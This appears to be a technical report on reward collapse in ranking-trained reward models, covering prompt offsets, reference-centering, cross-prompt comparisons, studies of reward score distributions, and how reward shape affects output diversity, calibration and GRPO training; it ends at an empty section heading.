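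The independent features matter more than the missing bound. Suppose instead that the model has one weight and a single feature, the true quality of an answer. Four stories have qualities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and four answers about the capital have qualities of 1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0. Training can only increase the weight, so the scores stay proportional to quality and the two distributions keep their different shapes however long training lasts. Real networks lie somewhere between these cases, since similar completions share features but a large network can also memorize individual ones. Without a bound, whether the distributions of different prompts converge depends on how the network represents completions, not just on the form of the loss.

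### What a constant offset changes

The ranking loss does not determine each prompt's offset C(x), and in the simple case above training never changes it. Each comparison raises one score and lowers another by the same amount, so the prompt's average score stays at its initial value.

Reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift should not depend on the offset either. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use the known form of the ideal result. After training, the probability of completion y to prompt x is proportional to

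π_0(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/γ)

where π_0 is the language model before reinforcement learning and γ is the strength of the penalty. A constant added to every reward for the prompt multiplies all these terms by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The shape of the reward distribution doesn't cancel. Doubling a gap between two completions squares the factor by which training changes their relative odds.

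In practice, an offset can still cause trouble. Reinforcement learning algorithms estimate whether a reward is high or low for its prompt, and large differences in offset between prompts make that harder. Comparing rewards across prompts, for example to find the prompts on which a model does badly, also means comparing arbitrary constants. An offset also matters if a developer applies a nonlinear function to the rewards.

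### Centering on a reference answer

Wang and colleagues wanted to apply such a function because, under the formula above, raw Bradley-Terry rewards keep rising with improvements that people would barely notice. In their example, two answers beat a reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. With γ = 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the probability of the better answer relative to the other by about 10. If the reference is already good, the difference hardly matters, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

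Their solution defines a good answer as one that people would prefer to a chosen reference answer. The reward for training becomes

u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) )

which is the logarithm of the probability that y beats the reference. The offset C(x) appears in both scores and cancels. Well below the reference, the new reward rises in a straight line with the old one, and above it the reward flattens out. In the example, the advantage of the slightly better answer shrinks from a factor of 10 to about 1.01.

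The reference depends on the property. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that." For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the model before reinforcement learning and used the estimated 85th percentile of their rewards. They trained small reward models on Anthropic's public comparisons for each property, then trained a version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO at several penalty strengths. The transformed rewards gave higher win rates for the same amount of drift.

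Centering removes the offset but would not undo a collapse. The four stories have scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3, and the four answers about the capital have scores of 13, 11, 9 and 7. If the reference is the second-best score, both prompts become (2, 0, −2, −4) after centering, and their new rewards are both (−0.13, −0.69, −2.13, −4.02). A percentile of the prompt's own rewards always falls at the same place in a collapsed distribution, so every prompt gets identical rewards rather than similar ones.

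A fixed reference answer, such as a refusal, could behave differently. A refusal is worse than almost any story but arguably better than a wrong capital city. If the reward model has learned this, the refusal scores below all four stories and between the right and wrong answers about the capital. After the transformation, the stories all get rewards near zero and the wrong answers get clearly negative ones. This restores a difference between the prompts by adding one comparison per answer, against a reference that means the same for every prompt. Wang and colleagues used the fixed reference only for harmlessness and didn't look at reward distributions by type of prompt.

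### Comparing answers to different prompts

A more direct way to determine the offsets is to have labelers compare answers to different prompts. If they prefer a correct answer about New Zealand to a mediocre story, the loss includes the difference between those two answers' scores, so adding a constant to only one prompt's scores changes the loss.

The argument for reward collapse also does not hold for such comparisons, because the total utility no longer splits into one term per prompt and the best scores for one prompt depend on the other prompts. Suppose a labeler ranks two right answers about the capital first, then four stories, then two wrong answers about the capital. The log-sigmoid with c = 4 gives these eight completions scores of approximately (1, 1, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20, 0, 0), so the answers about the capital get (1, 1, 0, 0) and the stories get (0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20).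 The same loss that caused collapse when the two prompts were ranked separately now produces the two distributions that Song and colleagues wanted.

Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in limiting comparisons to a single prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't require this restriction. A longer version of their paper, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), argues that comparisons across prompts can be more reliable. Two answers from one language model to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality. Answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average, and labelers make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger.

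That result has two weaknesses here. It assumes that answer quality for each prompt has a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, which excludes closed-ended prompts with a cluster of right answers and a cluster of wrong ones. It also assumes that a labeler's accuracy depends only on how far apart two answers are in quality, whether or not they answer the same prompt. It is strange to ask whether "Wellington" is better than a decent short story, and people may disagree about what the question means. But comparing a wrong fact with a good story is easy, and the example above needs only such obvious comparisons, which would separate the two types of prompt.

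### Pushing the sum of rewards to zero

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) keeps the comparisons unchanged and adds a term to the loss to prevent overfitting. The term, called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, pushes the sum of the rewards in each training batch toward zero. A reward model's score is the product of its final layer's weights and the network's internal representation of the completion. Hong and colleagues trace much of the overfitting to representations whose sizes vary too widely, which produces extreme rewards. The ranking loss does not prevent extreme rewards as long as the gaps between them are right.

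The penalty applies to whole batches, but it also pushes each prompt's average reward toward zero. In any one batch, a prompt with an average reward of 5 could cancel another with an average of −5, but batches change from step to step. If every possible batch had to sum to zero, swapping one prompt for another could not change the sum, so every prompt's rewards would have to sum to the same value, which would be zero. The penalty only approximates this constraint.

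Compared with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, the method improved accuracy by more than 5% on difficult comparisons in the benchmark RM-Bench. When Hong and colleagues trained a language model with the resulting 8-billion-parameter reward model, its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by 7% and its answers became 40% shorter. These gains concern robustness to new prompts and answers, not whether reward distributions differ between prompts.

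According to the theory, the penalty should not affect collapse, because a model can satisfy it by changing the offsets without changing any gap between scores. If the shapes had already collapsed, equal sums would remove the last difference between prompts, and all of them would have the same set of scores. The penalty also removes real differences in average quality, such as when every sampled answer to one prompt is wrong. This matters little if the rewards are used only to compare answers to the same prompt.

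### When the offset does the damage

A drifting offset does little harm in a reward model because developers can subtract it later. The same drift is much more harmful when they apply a ranking loss directly to a language model, as Li and colleagues did in October 2026. A completion's score is then the average log-probability that the model gives to its tokens (words or pieces of words). Lowering the scores of all four completions to a prompt by the same amount hardly changes the ranking loss, but the lost probability has to go to other text.

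Their main experiment trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on 5,383 lists of four answers about driving situations, ranked by how severe the physical consequences would be. Training succeeded by the usual measures, with the model putting the best answer first in 99.5% of 600 new lists. But within 504 steps, 89% of the probability that training had shifted away from the model's original predictions had gone to a single token, "textt", a fragment that the original model almost never produced. When the model wrote freely, 96% of its answers degenerated into repetition. Fourteen of the 17 base models collapsed in a similar way, most onto one token and two onto forms of "collision" or "crash".

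The cause was a shift in the model's internal representations that was nearly the same across token positions, prompts, and good and bad answers. In four of the collapsing runs, the shift by itself lowered the log-probability of all the answers by 15 to 65 nats per token, but changed the gap between good and bad answers by only 0.2 to 2.7. (A drop of 15 nats makes a token about 3 million times less likely.) When Li and colleagues added the shift to the original model, before any ranking training, it produced the favored token on every test prompt. Random shifts of the same size had no such effect. In the collapsed Llama-2 model, halving the shift's contribution to the output cut the share of degenerate answers on 60 test prompts from 100% to zero.

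The collapse in *ECHO* is nearly the opposite of reward collapse. Reward collapse happens because the ranking loss determines the best gaps between scores, and these are the same for every prompt. The language models in *ECHO* collapsed because of something the loss barely constrains. Reward collapse also restricts only the shapes that a reward model's scores can take and leaves the rankings intact, while the collapse in *ECHO* makes the text itself useless.

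The remedies also differ. Giving factual questions and stories different utility functions would change the gaps between answers but would not stop the shared shift from growing. Li and colleagues instead removed the shift from the scores of the worse answers before computing the loss, and penalized its size or its effect on individual tokens. With these changes, four base models trained for up to three times the usual length without collapsing and still ordered 94% to 96% of new pairs correctly.

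Collapse also depends on how hard the unbounded log-sigmoid loss pushes the gaps apart. The runs that collapsed fastest used a scale of c = 0.12, so by the 5/c rule the loss kept widening gaps until they reached about 42 nats per token. Standard direct preference optimization sums log-probabilities over the whole answer instead of averaging them, which lowers the stopping point to about 0.3 nats per token. It never collapsed, even with three times the usual training. The related method SimPO, which stops at about 2.4 nats per token, collapsed only in the longer runs that updated all of the model's weights.

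Across 17 runs on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, the runs that were more accurate on held-out comparisons tended to write answers that a separate reward model scored lower, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The strength of that relationship is uncertain because all 17 runs started from the same base model, and Li and colleagues repeated only their main settings with different random seeds.

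## Looking for the effect in other reward models, 2024 to 2026

To test directly for reward collapse, researchers could score many answers to open-ended and closed-ended prompts with the same trained reward model, then compare the shapes of the two sets of reward distributions. Published studies of other teams' reward models don't make this comparison, though several measure something close to it.

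### Two clusters of scores on math problems

The clearest look at score distributions prompt by prompt is a side result in *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025). To develop a way of picking better answers with a reward model, Faria and Smith needed to know how its scores spread out. They sampled 1,024 answers to each of nine grade-school math problems from GSM8K, using the Tulu 3 language model before its preference training, and scored them with Tulu 3's reward model. The scores for each problem formed two clusters, and two other reward models produced the same pattern. Faria and Smith suspect the cause is the Bradley-Terry objective, which they think naturally separates answers into a preferred group and a rejected group.

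A math problem has right and wrong answers, so a good reward model should produce two clusters. The histograms therefore can't show whether the clusters come from the objective or the question. Answers to an open-ended prompt, such as a request for a short story, would separate the two explanations, because reward collapse predicts that their rewards would also fall into two clusters. Faria and Smith tested their method on IFEval, a set of requests with explicit constraints that they treat as open-ended, but they show histograms only for the math problems.

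Cluster sizes could also help show whether rewards have collapsed. If the language model solves a problem 90% of the time, about 90% of its answers should be in the upper cluster, and if it solves a problem half the time, about 50% should be. Under complete collapse, the cluster sizes and the distance between clusters would be the same for every problem, and only the offset would differ. Faria and Smith fitted two normal distributions to each problem separately, and their formulas let each cluster's size, position and width depend on the prompt. They do not compare cluster sizes with the share of right answers, although GSM8K's answer key would make that easy.

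Their other results suggest that the clusters do not match right and wrong answers exactly. Choosing the answer that the Tulu 3 reward model scored highest out of 1,024 gave the right answer on 74.3% of GSM8K problems, while choosing the most common answer did so on 86.3%. On at least 12% of the problems, the most common answer was right and the top-scoring one was wrong. A few wrong answers with very high scores are enough to cause this, so the upper cluster could still consist mostly of right answers.

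The choice of training pairs could explain the clusters in one of the other reward models without collapse. Faria and Smith trained it on math problems, with 64 pairs of answers per problem, and used the known solutions to choose the pairs. If each pair contained a right answer and a wrong one, the training data had no comparisons between two right answers. An ordinary log-sigmoid loss then produces two clusters, as it does when a developer drops tied pairs.

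### Score gaps when people disagree

With one pair of answers per prompt, the theory predicts only that a model trained to the optimum gives every pair the same reward gap, whether one answer is clearly better or people are evenly split. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the gaps on these two kinds of pair.

They obtained the individual annotators' labels for two datasets that had previously released only combined labels. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people rated both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

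Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained one version on the majority's choice for each pair and the other on every annotator's label separately. On 500 held-out MultiPref pairs and 576 from HelpSteer2, they recorded the probability that each model gave to the answer it scored higher. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4.

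| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Annotators disagreed | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Annotators strongly preferred opposite answers | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

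On MultiPref, the models favored one answer as strongly when people disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the reward gap between the two answers was slightly narrower for disputed pairs. In both datasets, the gap was clearly narrower for pairs that most annotators called ties, so the models had not given every pair the same gap.

The results for models trained on all the labels are more surprising. In theory, a Bradley-Terry model trained on every label gives a pair with a two-to-two split a reward gap of zero. Using all the labels did narrow the gaps, but by about as much for agreed pairs as for disputed ones. The theoretical result holds when the model can set each pair's gap separately. For a new pair, the model must predict from the text whether people will disagree, and these models mostly could not.

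The text does contain some clues about which pairs people will disagree on. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models that output a distribution for each answer, either as a mean and a variance or as probabilities of the ratings from 1 to 5. Given one pair with strong disagreement and one without, these models identified the disputed pair 58% to 65% of the time. Choosing the pair with the smaller gap between rewards in ordinary reward models was right 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Nvidia's released 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model did worst on MultiPref, at 40%, so its gaps tended to be wider on the pairs that divided people.

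The ranking loss is probably not the main cause. On HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained models to predict the ratings directly with a squared-error loss, which does not use rankings and so cannot cause reward collapse. With combined labels, the average gap was 0.81 rating points on agreed pairs, 0.71 on disputed pairs and 0.83 on pairs with strong preferences in both directions. These models were also no better than chance at identifying strong disagreement. The problem seems to be one of prediction, which would affect any model that gives each answer a single score.

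Disagreement between annotators is also a poor measure of how open-ended a prompt is. In a sample of disputed pairs, the most common source of disagreement was answer length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Taste in creative writing played a part in 14% and 22%. Errors that annotators missed or judged differently accounted for 14% and 24%, and some of those were on questions with a right answer. One question asked for an efficient algorithm to find a generator of a group of integers, and the two answers named different unsuitable methods. The study shows that reward gaps carry little information about agreement, as one would expect of a collapsed model, but it does not compare creative prompts with factual ones or examine the shape of reward distributions.

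### Offsets that turn out to mean something

Released reward models also show that a loss function can be a poor guide to what a network learns. A ranking loss does not constrain each prompt's offset, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether the offsets of released models are arbitrary. They pooled the answers to 378 prompts from Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset, four per prompt, and kept the 30% with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of 12 separate answers to the same prompt, which removes the offsets without changing the ranking within any prompt.

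Human raters had scored the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Answers chosen at random averaged 2.83, and those chosen by the raw scores of six reward models averaged 3.20 to 3.33. Removing the offsets lowered the average for every model. The three models trained on pairs lost 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33 points, and the three trained on ratings lost 0.07 to 0.15. The Tulu 3 reward model, which had not been trained on HelpSteer data, lost the least of the pair-trained models.

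The offsets of the pair-trained models therefore contained information about which prompts had received better answers, although the pairwise loss does not train models to learn this. This is probably because a network uses many of the same features for every prompt. If accurate, complete writing raises the score for one prompt, it probably does so for others, so a prompt with four good answers gets a high average score.

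Shared features might preserve the shapes of the distributions in the same way. A network that has learned to recognize factual errors could give three wrong answers similar scores, even though spreading those scores apart would lower the ranking loss. This is only an analogy, because the experiment measured levels and not shapes. But it is a reason to doubt that a released model, trained for a pass or two over varied data, has the distributions that the theory derives for the optimum.

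### Models that score the answer and neglect the prompt

Some studies that appear to bear on reward collapse change the prompt and keep the answers. Mao and colleagues found that the gaps in a released model stayed near their original values under random prompts. They also proposed a way to measure how much of a gap depends on the prompt, by dividing the gap into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the two answers, and a prompt-related part. Subtracting the prompt-free part makes the model favor neither answer on average, over all the prompts the pair could belong to.

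Suppose a model scores "Wellington" 4 points above "Canberra" when the question is about New Zealand, and 2 points above it when the question is about Australia. If the two questions are equally likely, the prompt-free gap is 3, and the question changes it by only 1 in either direction. A model that used the question properly might have gaps of 4 and −4, which give a prompt-free gap of 0.

To show how ordinary training goes wrong, Mao and colleagues added copies of existing pairs with the preference reversed. They added a sentence to each copy's prompt asking for the longest or shortest possible answer, which justified the reversed preference. Ordinary training on this data produced a model that judged by length. Its average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained without the copies. Postponing pairs that already had a large prompt-free gap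 raised average accuracy to 51.6%. On ordinary preference data, the same method raised average accuracy from 72% to 82% for a model based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested mismatched prompts, but they measured the score of a single answer, whereas Mao and colleagues measured the gap between two. For five of the reward models, pairing an answer with a random wrong prompt lowered its score by between 1.1 and 3.7 standard deviations. Between 88% and 99% of the answers scored higher with their own prompt than with any of four wrong ones, which would happen 20% of the time by chance. Both studies' results can hold, because a wrong prompt can lower the scores of both answers by a similar amount and leave the gap in place. For example, if the question is about a capital city and both answers are stories, a model can detect that both are off topic and still score the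 better-written one higher, which isn't obviously a mistake.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a benchmark, avoids the ambiguity by using prompts that each have a different best answer. Language models wrote four answers to the same request in different styles, such as terse and formal or casual and detailed. They then wrote a tailored prompt for each answer, making it the best of the four for that prompt. For instance, a legal definition of armed robbery fits one prompt, and a chatty explanation for a workshop with teenagers fits another. The benchmark has 1,097 such sets, and people checked a random 20% of them.

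A reward model that ignored the prompt would always choose the same answer and be right 25% of the time. The best of 24 models was right 49.27% of the time, and the Tulu 3 reward model 39.26%. On pairs, where a model that ignored the prompt would score 50%, they scored 69.97% and 62.68%. These models use the prompt, but often not enough to overcome a general preference for one of the answers.

A fully collapsed reward model could still get a perfect score on this benchmark by putting the right answer first under every prompt. The benchmark would not detect that the three unsuitable answers should perhaps have had similar scores. The remedies also differ. Choosing a utility function for each prompt changes the score gaps that training aims for but doesn't teach the model to use the prompt, whereas Mao and colleagues' training method makes the model rely more on the prompt without changing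 the optimal scores.

### Math solutions without the question

Another test of this kind used reward models for mathematical reasoning. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied outcome reward models, which score a complete solution, and process reward models, which score each step. They had these models score solutions after removing the question, replacing it with another problem's question, or changing its numbers.

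Removing the question changed the ranking of the solutions less than any other change they compared, such as cutting the first half of the steps. They also measured how often the top-scoring solution was correct, averaged over four sets of math problems. The table shows their results for the largest number of solutions they tried with each model, 16 for the Skywork models and 8 for the Llama models.

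| Reward model | No reward model | Original question | Question removed | Another problem's question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork process model, 7 billion parameters | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama outcome model, 8 billion parameters | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama process model, 8 billion parameters | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

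Without the question, the models kept 71% to 93% of the improvement from using a reward model. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models score solutions on self-consistency rather than on whether they solve the problem.

The last column weakens that conclusion. A model that ignored the question would choose the same solutions whichever question came with them. With the wrong question, the two Llama models did worse than using no reward model, and the larger Skywork model lost nearly all of its advantage. Changing only the numbers in the question also changed the scores a lot, especially on GSM8K. A written solution usually repeats the important facts of the problem, so a model can probably infer a missing question, but a wrong question contradicts the solution.

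None of this is evidence for or against reward collapse. In the standard training that Xu and colleagues describe for such models, each solution is labeled right or wrong, and the loss treats each one separately. The best score for a solution is then the probability that it is correct. Like a verifier, this loss avoids the cause of reward collapse, so these models are useful for comparison with rank-trained ones but not as examples of the effect.

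### Reward models that would suit a direct test

Most of the rank-trained reward models in these studies learned from pairs, for which the theory predicts no distinctive shape, so they are not ideal for testing it. A better subject would be Starling, a reward model that Berkeley researchers trained on GPT-4's rankings of seven answers per prompt. Complete rankings by a single judge are close to what the 2023 argument assumes.

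Starling's training used a loss for whole rankings instead of pairs. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, with the best of seven answers first, then the best of the remaining six, and so on. This loss also depends only on the seven scores and not on the prompt, so the argument for collapse still holds. When all the gaps are large, each choice contributes a loss of approximately

sum over lower-ranked answers j of e^(−(r_i − r_j))

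which is also what the log-sigmoid with c = 1 gives for the same pairs. In the simplest unbounded case, where the model can set each score independently, long training should therefore push the seven scores toward even spacing for every prompt. Evenly spaced scores for seven stories would prove little, because stories can decline steadily in quality. For seven answers about New Zealand's capital, a reward model that had not collapsed should leave one large gap between the right and wrong answers.

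Some developers also meet the theory's other main condition, a bounded range of scores. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model with a penalty that keeps its scores between −5 and 5, so that developers don't have to adjust the PPO settings for each new reward model. Under a log-sigmoid loss with c = 1, a range of 10 is equivalent to scores between 0 and 1 with c = 10. Ignoring the penalty's effect near the limits, the best scores for four ranked answers would be about 5, 1.7, −1.7 and −5, which are almost evenly spaced.

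InternLM2's reward model also receives a different system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) for each kind of preference, to indicate which standard applies. The 2023 argument implies that this would not prevent collapse, just as stating the question type in the prompt did not prevent it in the word-count experiment.

The easiest direct test would extend Faria and Smith's work. The Tulu 3 models, data and training code are public. Scoring 1,024 samples per prompt, as they did, for a few dozen story requests would show whether the two clusters appear there too. The test could also include factual questions that the language model answers correctly at different rates. If the upper cluster grew with the share of right answers and the stories formed a single broad peak, the reward model would have kept the distinction that collapse removes. That result would show that a widely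 used reward model had avoided the problem, but it would not refute the theory, because the model was trained on pairs and stopped well short of the optimum.

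## Whether the shape of the rewards changes the diversity of outputs

Reward collapse occurs in the reward model, so its importance depends on how it affects a language model trained on that model's scores. In a footnote, Song and colleagues suspect that it partly explains two problems that appear after preference training, GPT-4's poor calibration and mode collapse. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. A model with mode collapse gives nearly the same answer every time. Song and colleagues reason that a reward model that gives open-ended and closed-ended prompts the same reward distribution can't help a language model learn when to vary its answers. Neither of their two experiments trained a language model on the reward model's scores, so they did not test this explanation.

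### From rewards to probabilities

The usual objective in reinforcement learning allows a check on paper. Let q_i be the reference probability of answer i, meaning its probability before reinforcement learning, and let p_i be its probability afterwards. Training maximizes

sum of p_i r_i − β × sum of p_i log(p_i/q_i)

The last sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the strength of the penalty on drift. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best probabilities. Since they must add up to 1, r_i − β log(p_i/q_i) has to be the same for every answer at the optimum. Solving for p_i gives the formula behind the centered rewards described earlier, with β in place of γ:

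p_i proportional to q_i × exp(r_i/β)

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) compare two answers to show what this means for variety. The ratio of the answers' probabilities is their ratio under the reference model times exp((r_i − r_j)/β), so a small gap in reward can produce a large gap in probability. With β = 0.001, their example of a low setting, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Two answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio, however small β is.

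### Eight equally likely answers

Suppose a language model starts with eight equally likely answers to a prompt. The table shows the effective number of answers it keeps under three reward shapes. This number is the exponential of the entropy, which is 8 when all the answers are equally likely and 1 when the model always gives the same one. The figures were calculated for this report from the formula, not taken from a paper.

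| Rewards for the eight answers | β = 0.05 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced from 1 to 0 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 6.6 |
| 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

The top row is close to the optimum for −1/z, and the middle row is the log-sigmoid optimum with c = 4. The bottom row is the optimum for a linear utility, a polarized distribution with all the scores at the two ends of the range.

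When β is 0.05, evenly spaced rewards put 94% of the probability on the best answer, and polarized rewards give each of the top four answers 25%. When β is above about 0.23, evenly spaced rewards produce the more diverse outputs, because the penalty then keeps a meaningful probability on most of the middling answers, while polarized rewards still sharply lower the probability of half of the answers.

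This is a problem for the prompt-aware remedy, which gives open-ended prompts the utility −1/z partly to encourage diverse responses. When the penalty on drift is weak, the effective number of responses to a short-story request falls to about one, while a factual question with four right answers keeps all four. Giving the top responses equal rewards would have preserved more variety.

The same difference appears with far more than eight possible answers, as real prompts have. Suppose the model could write 10,000 equally likely stories. If their rewards are evenly spread between 0 and 1, training with β = 0.05 reduces the effective number of stories to 1,360, and β = 0.001 reduces it to 27. With a polarized reward that gives half of the stories 1 and the other half 0, the effective number is 5,000 for both values of β.

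### Calibration

The same formula partly explains how reward collapse could harm calibration. Suppose a model gives Wellington a probability of 60% and Auckland 40%, and the reward model can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. A good reward model would score them about equally, and the odds would stay at 60 to 40. A collapsed one might still score them 0.303 apart, which is the gap between first and second place among four completions with the log-sigmoid utility and c = 4. With β = 0.05, that gap changes the odds by a factor of about 430. If Auckland gets the higher score, the language model gives the wrong answer a probability of more than 99%.

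But a reward model can cause overconfidence without having collapsed. If it scores one answer 1 and the other 0, it changes the odds by a factor of nearly 500 million, so it does more damage when the higher-scoring answer is wrong. The conjecture is therefore most plausible for questions that the reward model can't judge but scores as if it could.

### Why ties may not be enough

In theory, tied rewards preserve the model's original mix of good answers at the optimum, but training may not reach that optimum. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyzes a simplified model with no KL penalty, where a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Every mix of correct answers earns the same expected reward, but if one correct answer starts out even slightly more likely than the others, idealized training ends with that answer alone. This happens because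 a likelier answer is sampled more often, so it gets more of the updates, which make it likelier still.

A KL penalty works against this, but it may not be enough either. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a language model that can't represent the ideal mix of answers exactly. When β is small, any gain in the share of valid answers outweighs staying close to the original model, so the best mix the model can represent may be a narrow set of safe answers. This is a qualitative prediction, not a measurement.

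GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards, using Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, which raises the reward of good answers that the original model rarely produced. By the formula, a good answer that was one tenth as likely as another needs an extra reward of β × log 10, or 0.115 when β is 0.05, to become equally likely. They report more variety without a loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. The method requires identifying the good answers, and a polarized reward does that more directly than an evenly spread one.

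Changing the objective can also reverse which reward shape gives more diverse outputs. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximizing expected reward, and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. Without a KL penalty, this makes an answer's probability proportional to its reward. The eight evenly spaced rewards would then leave an effective 6.1 answers, and the polarized ones 4.0. For a model trained this way, spreading out the rewards for stories would have the effect Song and colleagues intended.

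### The case for graded rewards

The best reply to the worked example is that variety isn't the only goal. If the eight stories decline steadily in quality, evenly spaced rewards are accurate, and a model that mostly writes the best one is doing what its developer asked. Giving the top four the same reward would ignore real differences in quality to keep the model writing its fourth-best story as often as its best. A developer who wants more variety can raise β, and the table shows that evenly spaced rewards then leave more variety than polarized ones.

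This reply is strong when the gaps between rewards measure quality, but in a collapsed reward model the gaps come from the ranks. Training then concentrates on the top-ranked story just as sharply when readers can barely tell the stories apart as when one is clearly better.

Even accurate reward gaps can produce too little variety when people's tastes differ. Suppose 60% of readers prefer story A to story B, and the reference model writes both equally often. A Bradley-Terry reward model with c = 1 gives them a gap of 0.41. With β = 1, the trained model writes A 60% of the time, matching readers' preferences. With β = 0.1, it writes A 98% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) attributes a bias of this kind to the KL penalty and calls the extreme case preference collapse. This bias can occur without reward collapse, so a loss of variety after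 preference training is weak evidence of reward collapse.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

The shape of the rewards also affects how fast a language model learns. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied reward variance, which measures how far apart a reward model's scores are for the answers the language model is likely to give. They prove that when the variance V is low, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order V^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of eight therefore doubles this lower bound, even if the reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly.

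"Reward Collapse" tests this with Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using a strong reward model called ArmoRM as a stand-in for human judgment. The experiment used five reward models trained on different mixtures of data, and a sixth built to rank every pair exactly as ArmoRM did but score the answers close together. The sixth had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five. The language model improved more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. After one pass through the data, improvement as measured by ArmoRM had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

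In the worked example with eight equally likely answers, the variance is 0.25 for the polarized rewards, 0.15 for the log-sigmoid ones and 0.11 for the evenly spaced ones. By this measure, polarized rewards should train a language model fastest, although the cube root in the bound makes the expected advantage modest. Under complete collapse, the variance would be the same for every prompt at the start of training.

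Multiplying the rewards by a constant doesn't solve the problem. Razin and colleagues explain that when the variance is low, noise can dominate the estimate of which way to adjust the model, and scaling up the rewards magnifies that noise too. In their preliminary experiments, rescaling did not change the results.

### Rescaling within each prompt

Many developers now use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which rescales rewards during training. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of answers, often eight. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that answer.

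Subtracting the average removes each prompt's offset, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Four stories with rewards of 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 and 0 get the same advantages as four with 6, 4, 2 and 0. This removes some of what a good reward model has learned, such as the much wider range of rewards for the capital question in the earlier example with repeated labels.

The shape survives. These are the advantages for eight answers, calculated with the usual formula for a sample's standard deviation.

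| Rewards for the eight answers | Advantages, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 1.43, 1.02, 0.61, 0.20, −0.20, −0.61, −1.02, −1.43 |
| 1, 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 | 1.21, 1.21, 0.72, 0.24, −0.24, −0.72, −1.21, −1.21 |
| Four right, four wrong | 0.94 for each right answer, −0.94 for each wrong one |
| One right, seven wrong | 2.47 for the right answer, −0.35 for each wrong one |

A reward model that had collapsed would still produce the same advantages for every prompt, and one that hadn't would still produce different ones.

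Rescaling can do harm of its own when all the answers are about equally good. If eight stories have rewards between 0.500 and 0.507, GRPO stretches the differences to the same scale as large ones, even if they are only noise. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), models trained with the original GRPO to predict people's choices between two options converged on a single repetitive chain of reasoning that always predicted a 50% chance for each option. Omitting the normalization step helped, while several other changes did not. This result comes from one dataset, with rewards based on prediction errors rather than a ranking, but it shows that rescaling can contribute to a loss of variety.

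### Rewards made from ranks

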